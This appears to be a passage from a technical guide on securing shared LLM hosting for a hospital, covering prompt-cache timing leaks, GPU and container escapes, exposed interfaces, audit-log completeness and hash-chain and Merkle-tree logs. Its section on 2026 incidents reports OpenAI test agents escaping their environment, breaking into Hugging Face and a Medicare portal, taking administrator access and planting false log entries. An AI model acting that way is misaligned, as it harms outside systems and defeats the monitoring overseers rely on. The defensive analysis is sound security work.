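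Checking whether a known prompt is in the cache is much easier than reconstructing an unknown one. Gu and colleagues could not reconstruct prompts in a practical way, partly because the cache stores each guess, which spoils the next measurement. In current versions of vLLM, an attacker must also guess a whole block of 16 tokens before seeing any effect. Addagada estimates that a block of free text has about 10<sup>83</sup> possibilities.

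Templates remove most of that protection. Suppose every hospital request begins with the same instructions followed by a patient number. Someone who knows the template can insert a number, send one request, and learn from the delay whether a doctor has recently asked about that patient. Repeating this for a list of numbers would reveal who is being treated, even if the person never sees any patient's notes.

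vLLM's remedy is a cache salt, an extra value that goes into the hash of the first block. Because vLLM chains its block hashes, requests with different salts can't match anywhere. The gateway should derive the salt from the authenticated user and a secret, because an attacker who can copy another user's salt gets back into that user's cache. If the hospital had 40 wards with a salt each, the server would store the standing instructions 40 times instead of once, a small price at a million requests a day. Addagada proposes adding the salt only where the private text begins, and estimates that this would keep about 93 percent of the time saved by full sharing. That estimate rests on calculation, and Addagada tested the defence only in simulation.

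Other defences leave the cache shared and disguise differences in response time. According to *Mirage* (2026), giving each user a separate cache removes timing signals between users but loses the benefit of shared prefixes. *Mirage* instead disturbs the timing once it detects a pattern of probing, so it only works if it recognises the attack. Disguising the timing also achieves little if the service reports the number of cached tokens in its responses.

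#### When a gateway undoes the separation

Providers usually keep a separate cache for each customer account, but a gateway that forwards everyone's requests under its own account makes them all look like one customer. In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in late 2025 and found no cache sharing between accounts that connected directly. When accounts connected through OpenRouter, a service that resells access to many models, sharing occurred at all three providers. At Groq, every cross-account probe reported a cache hit, and at OpenAI 4.8 percent did. The sharing stopped when customers supplied their own provider keys.

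Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *KeyPooling*, found the same weakness in all five open-source gateways they tested when customers shared a provider credential. On OpenRouter, they found cross-account reads for 12 of 28 model labels. On one route, they also recovered eight consecutive positions of a planted text, but it carried only 16 bits of information, far less than private text such as a patient's notes.

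Their basic test takes four requests, and the hospital's auditor could run it with two accounts at the hosting firm. Account A sends a long random prompt, account B sends the same prompt, A repeats it, and B sends a different one. If the service reports cached-token counts of zero, positive, positive and zero, B's first request reused A's cache. The third request confirms that the cache was working, and the fourth confirms that the count isn't positive for every prompt. If the second count is zero and the third is positive, the test found no sharing on that route at that time. A gateway may send the next request by another route, so the auditor has to test the fallback routes too.

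### Tenant from tenant on one GPU

The driver and the GPU's memory hardware keep programs on the same GPU in separate address spaces. This protection has not always covered all of the GPU's memory. In January 2024 the security firm Trail of Bits reported LeftoverLocals, a flaw in GPUs from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination that let a program read what the previous program had left in the chip's fast local memory. The researchers used it to reconstruct another user's conversation with a model. They did not find the flaw on the NVIDIA GPUs they tested.

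Their method makes a good audit test. One program fills the memory with a recognisable pattern and exits. A second program, under another account, reads memory it has never written to and looks for the pattern. The auditor should repeat the test after every driver update.

One program may be able to change another's memory as well as read it. In 2025, researchers at the University of Toronto presented GPUHammer, an attack that does this by flipping bits. On an NVIDIA A6000, a single flipped bit cut the accuracy of an image-recognition model from 80 percent to 0.1 percent. NVIDIA recommends switching on error-correcting memory, which repairs single flipped bits but somewhat reduces speed and capacity. The auditor can check whether it is on in a minute, since the driver reports its status.

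### Container from host

A container is a group of ordinary processes that the Linux kernel gives a restricted view of files, networks and other processes. Containers share the host's kernel, so a serious kernel flaw can let a process escape its container. GPU containers also need the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which runs on the host with high privileges and makes the GPU and its driver files available to each container at startup.

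In July 2025 the security firm Wiz reported that one of the NVIDIA Container Toolkit's start-up steps accepted settings from the container image. A malicious image could use this to take control of the host and every other container on it. NVIDIA fixed the flaw, CVE-2025-23266, in version 1.17.8. An earlier flaw with a similar effect, CVE-2024-0132, needed a second fix because the first was incomplete. A version number is therefore weaker evidence than a test, and the auditor should use a copy of the machine to run a harmless test image that attempts the forbidden action.

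The hospital doesn't run strangers' images, but an attacker could first take over the program inside a legitimate container. In August 2025, Wiz reported three flaws that made this possible in Triton, NVIDIA's inference server. One was an error message that revealed the name of an internal memory area. Combined with the other two, it let an outsider take over the server without logging in. NVIDIA fixed all three in release 25.07.

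Tokarev and Itach (2026), in *Breaking Local AI Runtimes*, report ten vulnerabilities in llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers. Underhill (2026), in *DEF CON 34*, describes them as memory-safety flaws, which let the program read or write outside the memory intended for a task. Tokarev and Itach could not complete the disclosure process with the project's maintainers, and five of the ten flaws were apparently still unfixed when they checked on 1 June 2026.

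Besides checking software versions, the auditor checks what each container is allowed to do. The inference server needs access to its GPUs and model weights, but not administrator rights, write access to the host's files or access to the socket that controls other containers. An intruder could use any of these to escape the container without exploiting a new flaw.

### Management interface from network

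Firewalls and passwords can protect the interfaces that start programs, change settings and pass internal messages, but often nobody has set them up. In a May 2026 piece contributed to The Hacker News, the security vendor Intruder described a scan of exposed AI services and reported that many projects don't enable authentication by default. Intruder sent the word "Hello" to more than 5,200 servers running Ollama, a program for hosting models. About 1,600 of them (31 percent) answered without requiring authentication, so anyone could use their models. Intruder, which sells scans of this kind, queried only servers that already listed a connected model to anyone who asked, so the percentage doesn't describe all Ollama installations.

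Ray, a framework that distributes programs across many machines, has a job interface that runs whatever program it receives. For years, the interface had no authentication. This is listed as a vulnerability, CVE-2023-48022, but Anyscale, the company behind Ray, disputes that it is a flaw because its documentation tells users to keep Ray inside a trusted network. The security firm Oligo reported attacks on exposed Ray clusters in 2024 and again in 2025. Version 2.52 added an optional token check. Whoever is responsible for securing Ray, an auditor can test whether the hospital's installation accepts a job from somebody who shouldn't be able to submit one.

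Internal connections need the same test. In November 2025 Oligo reported unsafe deserialisation in Meta's Llama Stack, vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and other inference software. Deserialisation turns received bytes back into program objects. The software used pickle, a Python format that can contain instructions that run during the conversion, so anyone who could reach the internal socket could run code on the server. Oligo traced the flaw to code that developers had copied from one project to another. A hosting firm that kept SGLang as a backup for vLLM would therefore have had the same flaw in both. Meta replaced the format, NVIDIA added a check on the message's sender, and vLLM made a newer engine without the flaw its default. Oligo considered SGLang's fixes incomplete at the time.

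The auditor should scan from the internet, from the hospital's network, and from another machine on the hosting firm's internal network, and compare the open ports with the list of interfaces that should exist. An outside scan alone would miss sockets like those in Oligo's report. The 17 vLLM processes in the hospital's example all run on one machine, so their internal sockets should refuse every connection from other machines.

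### How much separation to buy

The hosting firm could isolate its customers from each other more strongly. But with any isolation boundary outside the inference server, each customer needs its own copy of the model in GPU memory, and customers can no longer share batches.

| Separation | What it adds | What it costs | What tenants still share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | Separate memory for each inference server | A copy of the weights and a smaller batch per tenant | Kernel, files, driver, perhaps the GPU |
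| Container | Separate files and network, limits on resources | Little speed, but a privileged toolkit on the host | Kernel, driver, perhaps the GPU |
| Lightweight virtual machine | A separate kernel for each tenant | Some memory, slower starts, harder GPU set-up | Hypervisor and hardware |
| GPU partition | Reserved memory and processor units on one GPU | Fixed sizes, idle slices, a limit on model size | The chip, its firmware and driver, the host |
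| Dedicated machine | No other tenant on the hardware | Payment for idle hours | Network, orchestrator, operator's staff |

Lightweight virtual machines add little overhead. Amazon's engineers reported in 2020 that each one in their Firecracker system started in about an eighth of a second and used less than five megabytes of extra memory. However, that design did not support GPUs. A GPU server has to give the virtual machine the whole device, which takes longer and normally prevents other tenants from using the GPU.

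Partitioning is of no use to the hospital because each copy of its model needs two whole GPUs, and NVIDIA's version divides a single GPU into as many as seven parts. If each tenant instead had a separate process, container or virtual machine, the eight-GPU machine could hold at most four tenants, one for each copy of the model.

A dedicated machine is the better choice for patient notes. It removes the risk of timing leaks and GPU attacks from other customers, and an auditor can confirm that a machine is dedicated more easily than that a partition works correctly. The cost depends on how uneven the traffic is. If the daytime peak is about 35 requests a second, three times the average, the hospital pays for a machine with two thirds of its capacity idle over the day.

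The hospital would no longer share the machine with other customers, but its wards would still share batches and a cache. The hospital could require a separate cache salt for each ward and have the auditor fuzz every new vLLM release on a test machine before the firm installs it. It could also reserve one of the four engines, in a separate container, for psychiatric notes. That would take a quarter of the machine's capacity even if psychiatry sent only 5 percent of the requests, so the hospital would have to decide whether those notes need more protection than the rest.

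## Deciding what to log and checking that nothing is missing

Tests of separation cover only the day the auditor runs them, so the hospital depends on the log for every other day. The record claim is that no log entries have been altered (integrity) and none are missing (log completeness). Before an auditor can check completeness, the hospital and the hosting firm have to agree on which events to log.

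### What to record at each layer

| Layer | Events that need an entry | Details to include |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Requests received, rejected, forwarded, answered or cancelled | Request ID, account, chosen server, routing rule |
| Inference server | Model loaded, answer started, finished or failed | Request and answer IDs, model and configuration version, token counts |
| Tools | Every call the model makes to another system, and its result | Call ID, ID of the original request, tool, permission used |
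| Orchestrator | Programs started, moved, updated or stopped | Hash of the image, machine, who ordered the change |
| Host and devices | Start-ups, driver and firmware updates, new virtual machines | Version before and after |
| Administrators | Logins, commands, changes to access rights | Named person, account, approval |
| Logging itself | Changes to filters, detail level or retention, pauses, deletions | Old and new setting, who changed it |

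People often forget the last row. An administrator could switch logging off for ten minutes, copy some notes and switch it on again. At the hospital's average rate, about 7,000 requests would go unrecorded. If the log store sends the hospital an entry as soon as anyone changes a logging setting, the hospital will know that logging was paused and who paused it.

The tools row is empty for now because the hospital's model only summarises text. If the hospital later let it fetch laboratory results, one request could set off a dozen reads in another system. Each read needs the ID of the original request, or the laboratory's log will show only that the summary service read a result, and nobody will be able to tell which doctor's request caused it. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, cite a figure of 45.6 percent for organisations that run their AI agents on shared keys, which causes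 the same problem. (An agent is a model that acts through tools.)

Otsuka and colleagues also distinguish four kinds of identity, each with an identifier that can be logged. A hash of the weights identifies the model, and a hash of the standing instructions helps identify how the operator has configured it. A short-lived certificate identifies the running process, and a token identifies whom the process is acting for. With all four in the log, an investigator can tell a change of model from a change of instructions.

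An entry for one finished summary might look like this:

| Field | Value | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Answer finished | Pairs with an earlier "request received" entry |
| Time | 2026-10-06 09:14:22.481 UTC | Puts events on different machines in order |
| Writer and number | API server 2, start-up 31, entry 118,205 | Reveals gaps |
| Request ID | H-0000482113, assigned by the hospital | Matches the hospital's own list |
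| Answer ID | A-77f0c2 | Matches the text on the ward's screen |
| Account | Surgical wards | Shows who asked without naming a patient |
| Weights hash | 9c41…e07b | Names the model |
| Instructions hash | 51d8…20aa | Names the standing instructions |
| Software and settings hash | e3b7…914c | Names the vLLM image and its configuration |
| Tokens in and out | 2,140 and 500 | Checks the invoice |
| Tool calls | 0 | Gives the number of tool entries to expect |
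| Result | Stopped at the length limit | Separates complete answers from cut-off ones |

Like the hosting firm's daily hash report, the weights hash doesn't prove which model ran, but auditors can compare it with other logs. If the hash changes between two entries and neither the inference server nor the orchestrator recorded an update, at least one log is wrong or incomplete.

The gateway should write one log entry before it forwards a request and another after the answer. If it wrote only at the end, a crash would leave no record of the requests in progress. The hospital and the firm also have to decide what happens when the gateway can't reach the log store. Refusing requests keeps the log complete but stops the ward's work. The hospital would probably prefer the gateway to keep forwarding requests, save entries on its own disk, and record when the outage began and ended.

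### Why a missing entry is harder to find than an altered one

An auditor checks a log entry's integrity by comparing it with something fixed earlier, such as its hash. If a program never writes entries for some kind of event, there is nothing to compare, so integrity checks can't reveal the omission, however good the cryptography. The auditor therefore needs a second source of information about what happened, preferably from a party the operator doesn't control.

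Most missing log entries probably have ordinary causes, such as a full disk, a crash that wiped entries still in memory, or a bug in a rarely used part of the program. Some systems deliberately keep only a sample of their entries to save space. An auditor should ask about sampling first, because it could explain most of the gaps.

### Three tests for missing entries

#### Reconciling counters

Suppose the hospital and the hosting firm compare their figures for one day:

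| Count | Who keeps it | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent | Hospital | 1,000,000 |
| Requests rejected | Hospital and gateway | 1,200 |
| Answers received | Hospital | 998,800 |
| Answers finished | Inference server | 998,000 |
| Output tokens billed | Billing system | 499,400,000 |

At 500 tokens each, 998,800 answers come to 499.4 million tokens, so the hospital's count agrees with the invoice. The inference server's log covers 800 fewer answers. Either the server lost 800 entries or another machine produced those answers. If all 800 fall within about a minute, a crash is the likely cause. If they are spread evenly over the day, the auditor should look for a routing rule that sends some requests elsewhere.

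Totals can also agree by accident, for example when 500 lost entries and 500 duplicates cancel out. Comparing request IDs is better. The hospital assigns the IDs, so it can match all one million against the gateway's log instead of checking a sample. This takes an ordinary computer a few seconds.

The comparison is reliable only to the extent that the counts are independent. The hosting firm's administrators control both the gateway's log and the server's, so agreement between those two is weak evidence that the firm is honest. The hospital has no list of administrator logins or software updates, but the auditor can compare the firm's log of these with the cloud company's record of virtual machines and with the firm's own approvals for planned changes. This test would miss an action that left no trace in any of these records.

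#### Sending known requests

An outside auditor may not have the hospital's full list of requests, or may want to check that the details in the entries are right. The auditor can then send test requests and look for them in the log. If the log misses a share *f* of requests at random, the chance that at least one of *n* tests is missing is

1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>

Suppose the auditor sends 3,000 test requests and finds a log entry for every one. If the log missed 0.1 percent of requests, the chance that at least one test would have had no entry is 1 − 0.999<sup>3,000</sup>, or about 95 percent. The auditor can therefore be 95 percent confident that the log misses no more than about 0.1 percent of requests. This bound is roughly three divided by the number of tests. At the hospital, 0.1 percent would be 1,000 unrecorded requests a day. Lowering the bound to ten a day would take 300,000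 tests, nearly a third as many as the hospital's real requests in a day.

The formula assumes that losses are random, but they often come in bursts. If the log store fails for 86 seconds a day, it loses the records of about 1,000 requests at the average request rate. An auditor who sends all 3,000 tests in a different hour will miss the outage. If the auditor instead sends one every 29 seconds throughout the day, about three will fall within the outage.

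The formula also assumes that the operator treats test requests like any others. An operator that can recognise the tests can log all of them and drop whatever it likes from the rest. It could leave out 50,000 of the hospital's requests a day, and the auditor would still find all 3,000 tests and report a loss of no more than 0.1 percent. Tests are easy to recognise if they come from the auditor's own account, repeat the same text or arrive at regular intervals. The auditor should therefore send them through the hospital's normal connection at irregular times, with invented patients in the hospital's usual templates. This makes the tests harder to recognise, but nobody can prove that the operator hasn't found some other clue.

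#### Looking for gaps in sequence numbers

If each program numbers its entries consecutively, a jump from 118,204 to 118,206 shows that entry 118,205 is missing. This check takes little work and covers the whole log, including administrator actions. Numbering usually restarts when a program does, so the sample entry also includes a start-up number. If the last entries are missing, there is no gap in the numbering, but the program can send the hospital its latest number every minute to limit how many entries can be lost unnoticed.

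Gaps in a log's sequence numbers appear only when an entry disappears after receiving a number. If the program never tried to record an event, there is no gap. An operator can also hide a deletion by renumbering the remaining entries, unless something such as a hash chain ties the entries together.

### The Copilot entries that never existed

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can read and summarise an organisation's documents. When it opens a file for a user, the customer's audit log should record the access. On 4 July 2025 Zack Korman, a technology executive at the security-training company Pistachio, noticed that it sometimes didn't. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* explains that if a user asked Copilot to summarise a file without linking to it, Copilot gave the summary but the log didn't record the access. This worked on any file, including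 ones the user had never opened through Copilot. An employee could use it to read documents unnoticed before leaving for a competitor, and a user could also trigger it by accident.

Korman reported the flaw to Microsoft the same day. On 7 July Microsoft wrote on its status page that it was reproducing the problem, but by 10 July Copilot's behaviour had already changed. On 2 August Microsoft told Korman that a full fix would arrive on 17 August and he could publish from the next day. It rated the flaw "important", one level below "critical", and gave it no CVE number because customers didn't have to install anything. In a call on 14 August, Microsoft said it had no plans to tell customers. Korman later learned that Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security firm Zenity, had disclosed the same flaw a year earlier.

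heise online's *AI assistant* describes an empty log entry, while Korman describes an empty log. If there was an entry with no file name, an auditor could at least search for it. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* confirms the fix date but not which description is correct. Without an account from Microsoft, nobody outside the company can say how many accesses went unrecorded.

Sequence numbers would not have revealed an entry that Copilot never wrote. Sending 3,000 test requests would not have revealed the loss either if they all asked for a summary in the ordinary way, because it depended on the wording. Korman found the flaw through a kind of test request, while trying to trigger log entries for a product he was developing. An auditor should therefore vary the form of the test requests as well as send many of them.

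Counters would have been the best defence, but customers had no second record to compare with the Copilot log. According to Pistachio, the system was designed to log a file that Copilot opened only as a Copilot event, not also as an ordinary file access. If the storage service had separately recorded every read, comparing the two logs would have revealed the missing Copilot entries.

Microsoft's fix corrected logging from then on but did not restore the entries that were already missing. A customer who investigates a leak from June 2025 and doesn't know about the flaw may take the absence of an entry as proof that nobody opened the file. The hospital's contract should require the hosting firm to report every logging fault, including faults it has already fixed, with the dates and the kinds of event affected.

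### Records and delays in the 2026 incidents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Each company kept part of the record of the incident.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes more than 17,000 recorded events. The company used a language model to help rebuild the timeline from them in hours instead of days. Commercial models refused the work because the log was full of attack commands, so Hugging Face used an open-weight model on its own machines, which also kept the credentials in the log from leaving the company. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes a fuller reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Investigators recovered these actions from the agents' own logs and compared them with Hugging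 Face's separate platform logs, which made the account stronger than either source could alone.

OpenAI had records too, but took longer to connect them. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and responders traced it to a cybersecurity test but decided not to stop the run. On 5 July, after an outage, they found an unauthorised administrator-level account on an internal package server. They preserved the server's storage before rebuilding the server. The main intrusion at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face announced it on 16 July. OpenAI received a further alert on 19 July. It made the connection the next day, when it found credentials among the agents' files and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them.

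That was nine days after the main intrusion began. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. A more complete log might not have helped much, because people had already seen some of the important entries. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, but it made that estimate knowing what to look for. Its later timeline goes back to a file that agents wrote on 20 April, more than two months before the alert of 27 June.

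#### A completeness check after the event

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) includes an example of a completeness check. METR, which evaluates AI models, had the messages that the agents had left for one another on the package server and about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did. It picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the point where an agent wrote each one. It concluded that the agents in the transcripts had written well over 95 percent of the messages. Because many transcripts had missing parts, it estimated that it had only a bit over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the message board.

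A sample of 100 messages can't support a much stronger claim. Even if the investigators had traced every message in the sample, up to about 3 percent of all messages could still be missing, at 95 percent confidence.

The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so METR estimated them and checked the method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. METR also estimated that more than 7 percent of the transcripts contained false entries that the agents had created on purpose. The false entries it found were small and obvious. It saw no sign that agents had successfully deleted messages, but could not rule this out because agents had gained administrator access before OpenAI copied the message data. This is a reason for the hospital to send log entries to a machine that the software being logged cannot reach.

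#### The Medicare portal

The delay was longer in Australia. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to files on a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days later, after reviewing old records. It emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, after another 29 days, and staff saw the email the next day.

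Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the Australian investigation will also examine why government systems did not detect the breach. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that OpenAI executive Jason Kwon agreed Australia might never have found the breach without the company's email. The portal's owner therefore depended on records kept by OpenAI, whose own software had broken in.

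OpenAI was reviewing about 50 petabytes of records. Its statement that it found no evidence of access to patient records is reassuring only to the extent that the records under review are complete and the search was thorough.

### When the log itself is the risk

Privacy is a stronger reason than storage to keep full prompts and answers out of a log, because a log that includes them is a second copy of the patient notes, often with weaker protection than the first. Storage is rarely a reason to keep a log short. At one kilobyte per request, the hospital's metadata (the facts about each request, without its text) takes up about a gigabyte a day, and adding the full text might bring that to ten.

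In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found that anyone on the internet could open a database of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek without a password. The database held more than a million log lines, including users' chats and secret keys. An attacker could read them without breaking into the model or the inference server. DeepSeek closed the database after Wiz reported it.

One response is to log only metadata. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* explains that Microsoft deliberately keeps Copilot prompts and answers out of its main audit log. They are available through a separate tool for legal investigations, so routine monitoring doesn't expose them. Metadata can still be sensitive, because an entry that combines a patient number with the psychiatric ward's account reveals something about the patient. And if a doctor says that a summary left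 out an allergy, the metadata can't show whether it did.

Encryption keeps the text but limits who can read it. The logging program encrypts each entry with the hospital's public key, and only the hospital has the private key needed to decrypt it, so a thief who copies the log can't read the entries. The hosting firm could still copy notes while its software processes them, because this encryption protects only the log. If the hospital loses the private key, it can no longer read the text either.

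With a commitment, the log contains a short value that fixes the text instead of the text itself. The server picks a long random number *r*, calculates the SHA-256 hash of *r* followed by the text, and logs the result. It sends *r* to the hospital with the answer. If there is a dispute about the allergy, the hospital shows the auditor the summary and *r*, and the auditor repeats the calculation. A match shows that this is the text the server committed to. The random number prevents the guessing that templates allow in a shared prompt cache. Without it, somebody who stole the log could hash the template with a million patient numbers, probably in seconds, and see which ones matched. The hospital has to keep the text, and once it deletes both the text and *r*, the logged value has no practical use.

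Deleting records early limits how much a thief can find, but investigators often start late. If OpenAI had deleted its records after 30 days, it could not have found the Medicare breach 54 days later. Copilot customers would have needed more than a year of records to cover the whole period since Bargury's disclosure. The hospital could keep metadata and commitments for two years and encrypted text for 30 days, and stop deleting records as soon as anyone reports an incident.

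Gloria Z suggests instead that protected hardware run only software that sends every request through the required filters and audit logging. An auditor would check that this software is running and would not read users' chats. That could reduce the conflict between privacy and oversight, although somebody still has to decide what the software logs.

### Logging duties in the EU

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. This legal category covers certain sensitive uses and certain regulated products. The records must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, monitor it after its sale, and follow its operation. The article specifies minimum log contents only for some systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. These systems must log the start and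 end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

Article 19 requires the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, to keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period. None of the three articles sets a test for completeness, so a company could keep an incomplete log for six months without noticing.

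These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the listed sensitive uses and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law has moved the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. A program that only summarises notes may fall outside both groups. But if it counts as a medical device that needs an outside assessment, the 2028 date applies.

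The gateway and server logs may not be "under its control" in the hospital's case, because the hosting firm holds them. That firm may be neither the provider nor the deployer of the hospital's system, so the hospital should write the retention period into the contract instead of assuming that the Act covers those logs.

ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard in preparation, is meant to supply some of the missing technical detail. It describes common requirements for logging in AI systems and a shared structure for the information. In 2025 it was a draft open to votes and comments from national standards bodies. A supplier who claims to follow it should state which version, because a draft can change before publication. The hospital would still need its own list of events and its own tests for missing entries, since a shared format does not show that an operator has recorded everything.

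## Making logs tamper-evident

Sequence numbers reveal a deleted entry only if nobody renumbers the rest. A tamper-evident log ties its entries together so that an auditor can detect a later change, deletion or reordering. It can't reveal an event that no program recorded, and it can't stop anyone from destroying entries. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) points out that preventing destruction requires write-once hardware, such as a paper printout.

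### The hash chain

The simplest method stores a hash beside each entry and calculates it from the previous hash and the new entry:

h<sub>i</sub> = H(h<sub>i−1</sub> ‖ e<sub>i</sub>)

Here e<sub>i</sub> is the entry, H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and ‖ means concatenation. The chain starts from a fixed value. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a prototype that uses the word "GENESIS" for this value.

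SHA-256 takes too long to compute by hand, so this example uses a toy hash that multiplies the previous hash by 37, adds the entry and keeps the last three digits. The log records how many patient files an administrator copied on each of three days, and the chain starts from 100.

| Day | Files copied | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 100 × 37 + 12 = 3,712 | 712 |
| 2 | 480 | 712 × 37 + 480 = 26,824 | 824 |
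| 3 | 5 | 824 × 37 + 5 = 30,493 | 493 |

The administrator changes 480 to 30. An auditor who repeats the calculation gets 374 for day 2, but the log contains 824. If the administrator also replaces the day 2 hash, the hash for day 3 comes to 843 instead of 493. With the toy function, the administrator could avoid detection by writing 1,480, which also gives 824. Nobody knows how to find a substitute entry that produces the same hash with SHA-256.

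The administrator can cheat more easily, though, by replacing 493 with 843 as well, which makes the whole chain consistent again. The calculation uses no secret, so anyone who can edit the log can redo every hash after the change. For a day of the hospital's entries, a computer would need only seconds. Only someone who wrote down 493 beforehand can detect this. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what AI agents may do, acknowledges the same limit. It lets operators fetch the latest hash and store it elsewhere, for example in storage that locks files against changes.

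Storing the latest hash elsewhere is called anchoring. The hospital could collect it from the hosting firm every minute, or 1,440 times a day. At 32 bytes per hash, that is about 46 kilobytes a day. Each hash depends on all earlier entries, so the hospital could detect later changes to them. The firm could still rewrite what it logged since the last collection without detection, about 700 requests at the average rate.

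### Keys that change with every entry

Schneier and Kelsey wanted to protect a machine that can't report to a safe place all the time, such as an electronic wallet that only occasionally connects to a bank. Their method, forward-secure logging, adds a secret key to the chain and replaces the key after every entry. If the hospital's gateway used it, each entry would take three steps:

1. The gateway encrypts the entry and calculates the next chain hash, Y<sub>j</sub>.
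2. It uses the current key, A<sub>j</sub>, to calculate a message authentication code (MAC) of Y<sub>j</sub>. A MAC is a tag that nobody can produce without the key.
3. It calculates the next key by hashing the current one, A<sub>j+1</sub> = H(A<sub>j</sub>), and erases A<sub>j</sub>.

The hospital keeps the first key, A<sub>0</sub>, on a separate machine and can derive all the later keys from it to check every tag. An intruder who breaks into the gateway after entry 1,500 finds only key 1,501 and can't run the hash function backwards to get the earlier keys, so they can't forge the first 1,500 entries. The intruder can't read those entries either, because the gateway derives each entry's encryption key from that entry's A<sub>j</sub>. However, an intruder who arrives after the gateway writes an entry but before it erases the entry's key can alter that last entry.

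The protection ends when an intruder breaks in and gets the current key, because the intruder can then log anything. Schneier and Kelsey describe an attacker who writes log entries for a fake attack hours after the real one. A log with valid tags therefore can't prove that a machine was still uncompromised at a particular time.

Checking only the last entry's tag can miss tampering, as Ma and Tsudik showed in 2008 in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*. Schneier and Kelsey treat a valid tag on that entry as confirming all the earlier entries. Suppose the hospital received the log up to entry 1,000, the break-in came after entry 1,500, and an auditor copies the log at entry 2,000. The intruder can alter entries 1,001 to 1,500 and recalculate the chain from there. The tags on the altered entries no longer match, but the tag on entry 2,000 does, because the intruder made it with a valid key.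 An auditor who has the hospital check only that tag will accept the altered log, but checking every tag would reveal the changes.

Forward-secure logging relies on the machine working correctly until somebody breaks in. A dishonest hosting firm could keep a copy of A<sub>0</sub> instead of erasing it, then rewrite any entry it hasn't yet sent to the hospital.

### Merkle trees and short proofs

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) drops the assumption that the party keeping the log starts out honest. It treats that party as untrusted throughout and requires it to prove to auditors that old entries are still there and that today's log extends yesterday's. A hash chain makes these proofs large, because the auditor has to process everything between the entry and the latest hash. For a random entry in a log of 80 million, Crosby and Wallach put this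 at 800 megabytes, compared with about 3 kilobytes for their own design.

The design uses a Merkle tree, in which hashes are combined in pairs until one is left, the root. Certificate Transparency applies nearly the same tree to the certificates that identify websites. Browsers rely on these certificates, and the public logs let a site's owner notice if somebody has issued one without permission. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, define two kinds of hash:

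leaf = H(0x00 ‖ entry)

node = H(0x01 ‖ left ‖ right)

The different first bytes prevent anyone from passing off a node's contents as a log entry. If the number of entries isn't a power of two, the left side takes the largest power of two below it. Seven entries give this tree, where L4 is the leaf hash of entry 4 and N3–4 covers entries 3 and 4:

```
                    root
                 /        \
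            N1–4            N5–7
           /    \          /    \
       N1–2      N3–4   N5–6     L7
       /  \      /  \   /  \
      L1  L2    L3  L4 L5  L6
```

#### Inclusion: is this entry in the log?

Suppose the hospital has the root and wants proof that entry 4 is in the log. The hosting firm sends the entry and the hashes L3, N1–2 and N5–7. The hospital hashes the entry to get L4, combines L3 with L4 to get N3–4, combines N1–2 with N3–4 to get N1–4, and combines N1–4 with N5–7 to compute a root. If this matches the root it already had, entry 4 is in the log, unaltered and in that position.

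The proof needs at most one hash for each level of the tree. A year of hospital requests, with one entry each, produces 365 million entries. This is less than 2<sup>29</sup> (about 537 million), so the proof needs at most 29 hashes of 32 bytes, or 928 bytes. Ten years of entries would need only three more hashes. With a hash chain, the average proof for a single year would contain about 182 million hashes, or 5.8 gigabytes.

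These proofs are small enough to use routinely. In Certificate Transparency, a log that accepts a certificate returns a signed timestamp, and anyone who has seen the timestamp can later demand an inclusion proof. A log's failure to provide one is evidence against it. The hosting firm could return a similar signed receipt with every answer. The hospital could then demand proofs for all of its million daily requests and receive less than a gigabyte of data a day.

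#### Consistency: did the log only grow?

Suppose the hospital stored the root when the log had three entries, and the log now has seven. The firm sends L3, L4, N1–2 and N5–7. The hospital combines N1–2 with L3, which should give the old root. It then uses all four hashes to calculate the new root. If both results match, the firm has added entries without changing the first three. Laurie and colleagues put the maximum at one hash more than for an inclusion proof, so the proof for the hospital's year of entries would take at most 960 bytes.

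#### Searching and deleting

A proof for one entry doesn't show whether a list of search results is complete. Crosby and Wallach solve this by marking nodes in the tree. If the firm marks every administrator login, each node above a marked entry is marked too, and the marks are included in the hashes. An auditor who asks for all logins in a year receives them along with the hashes of the branches left out, and can check that none of those branches is marked. The list could still omit a login that the firm failed to mark.

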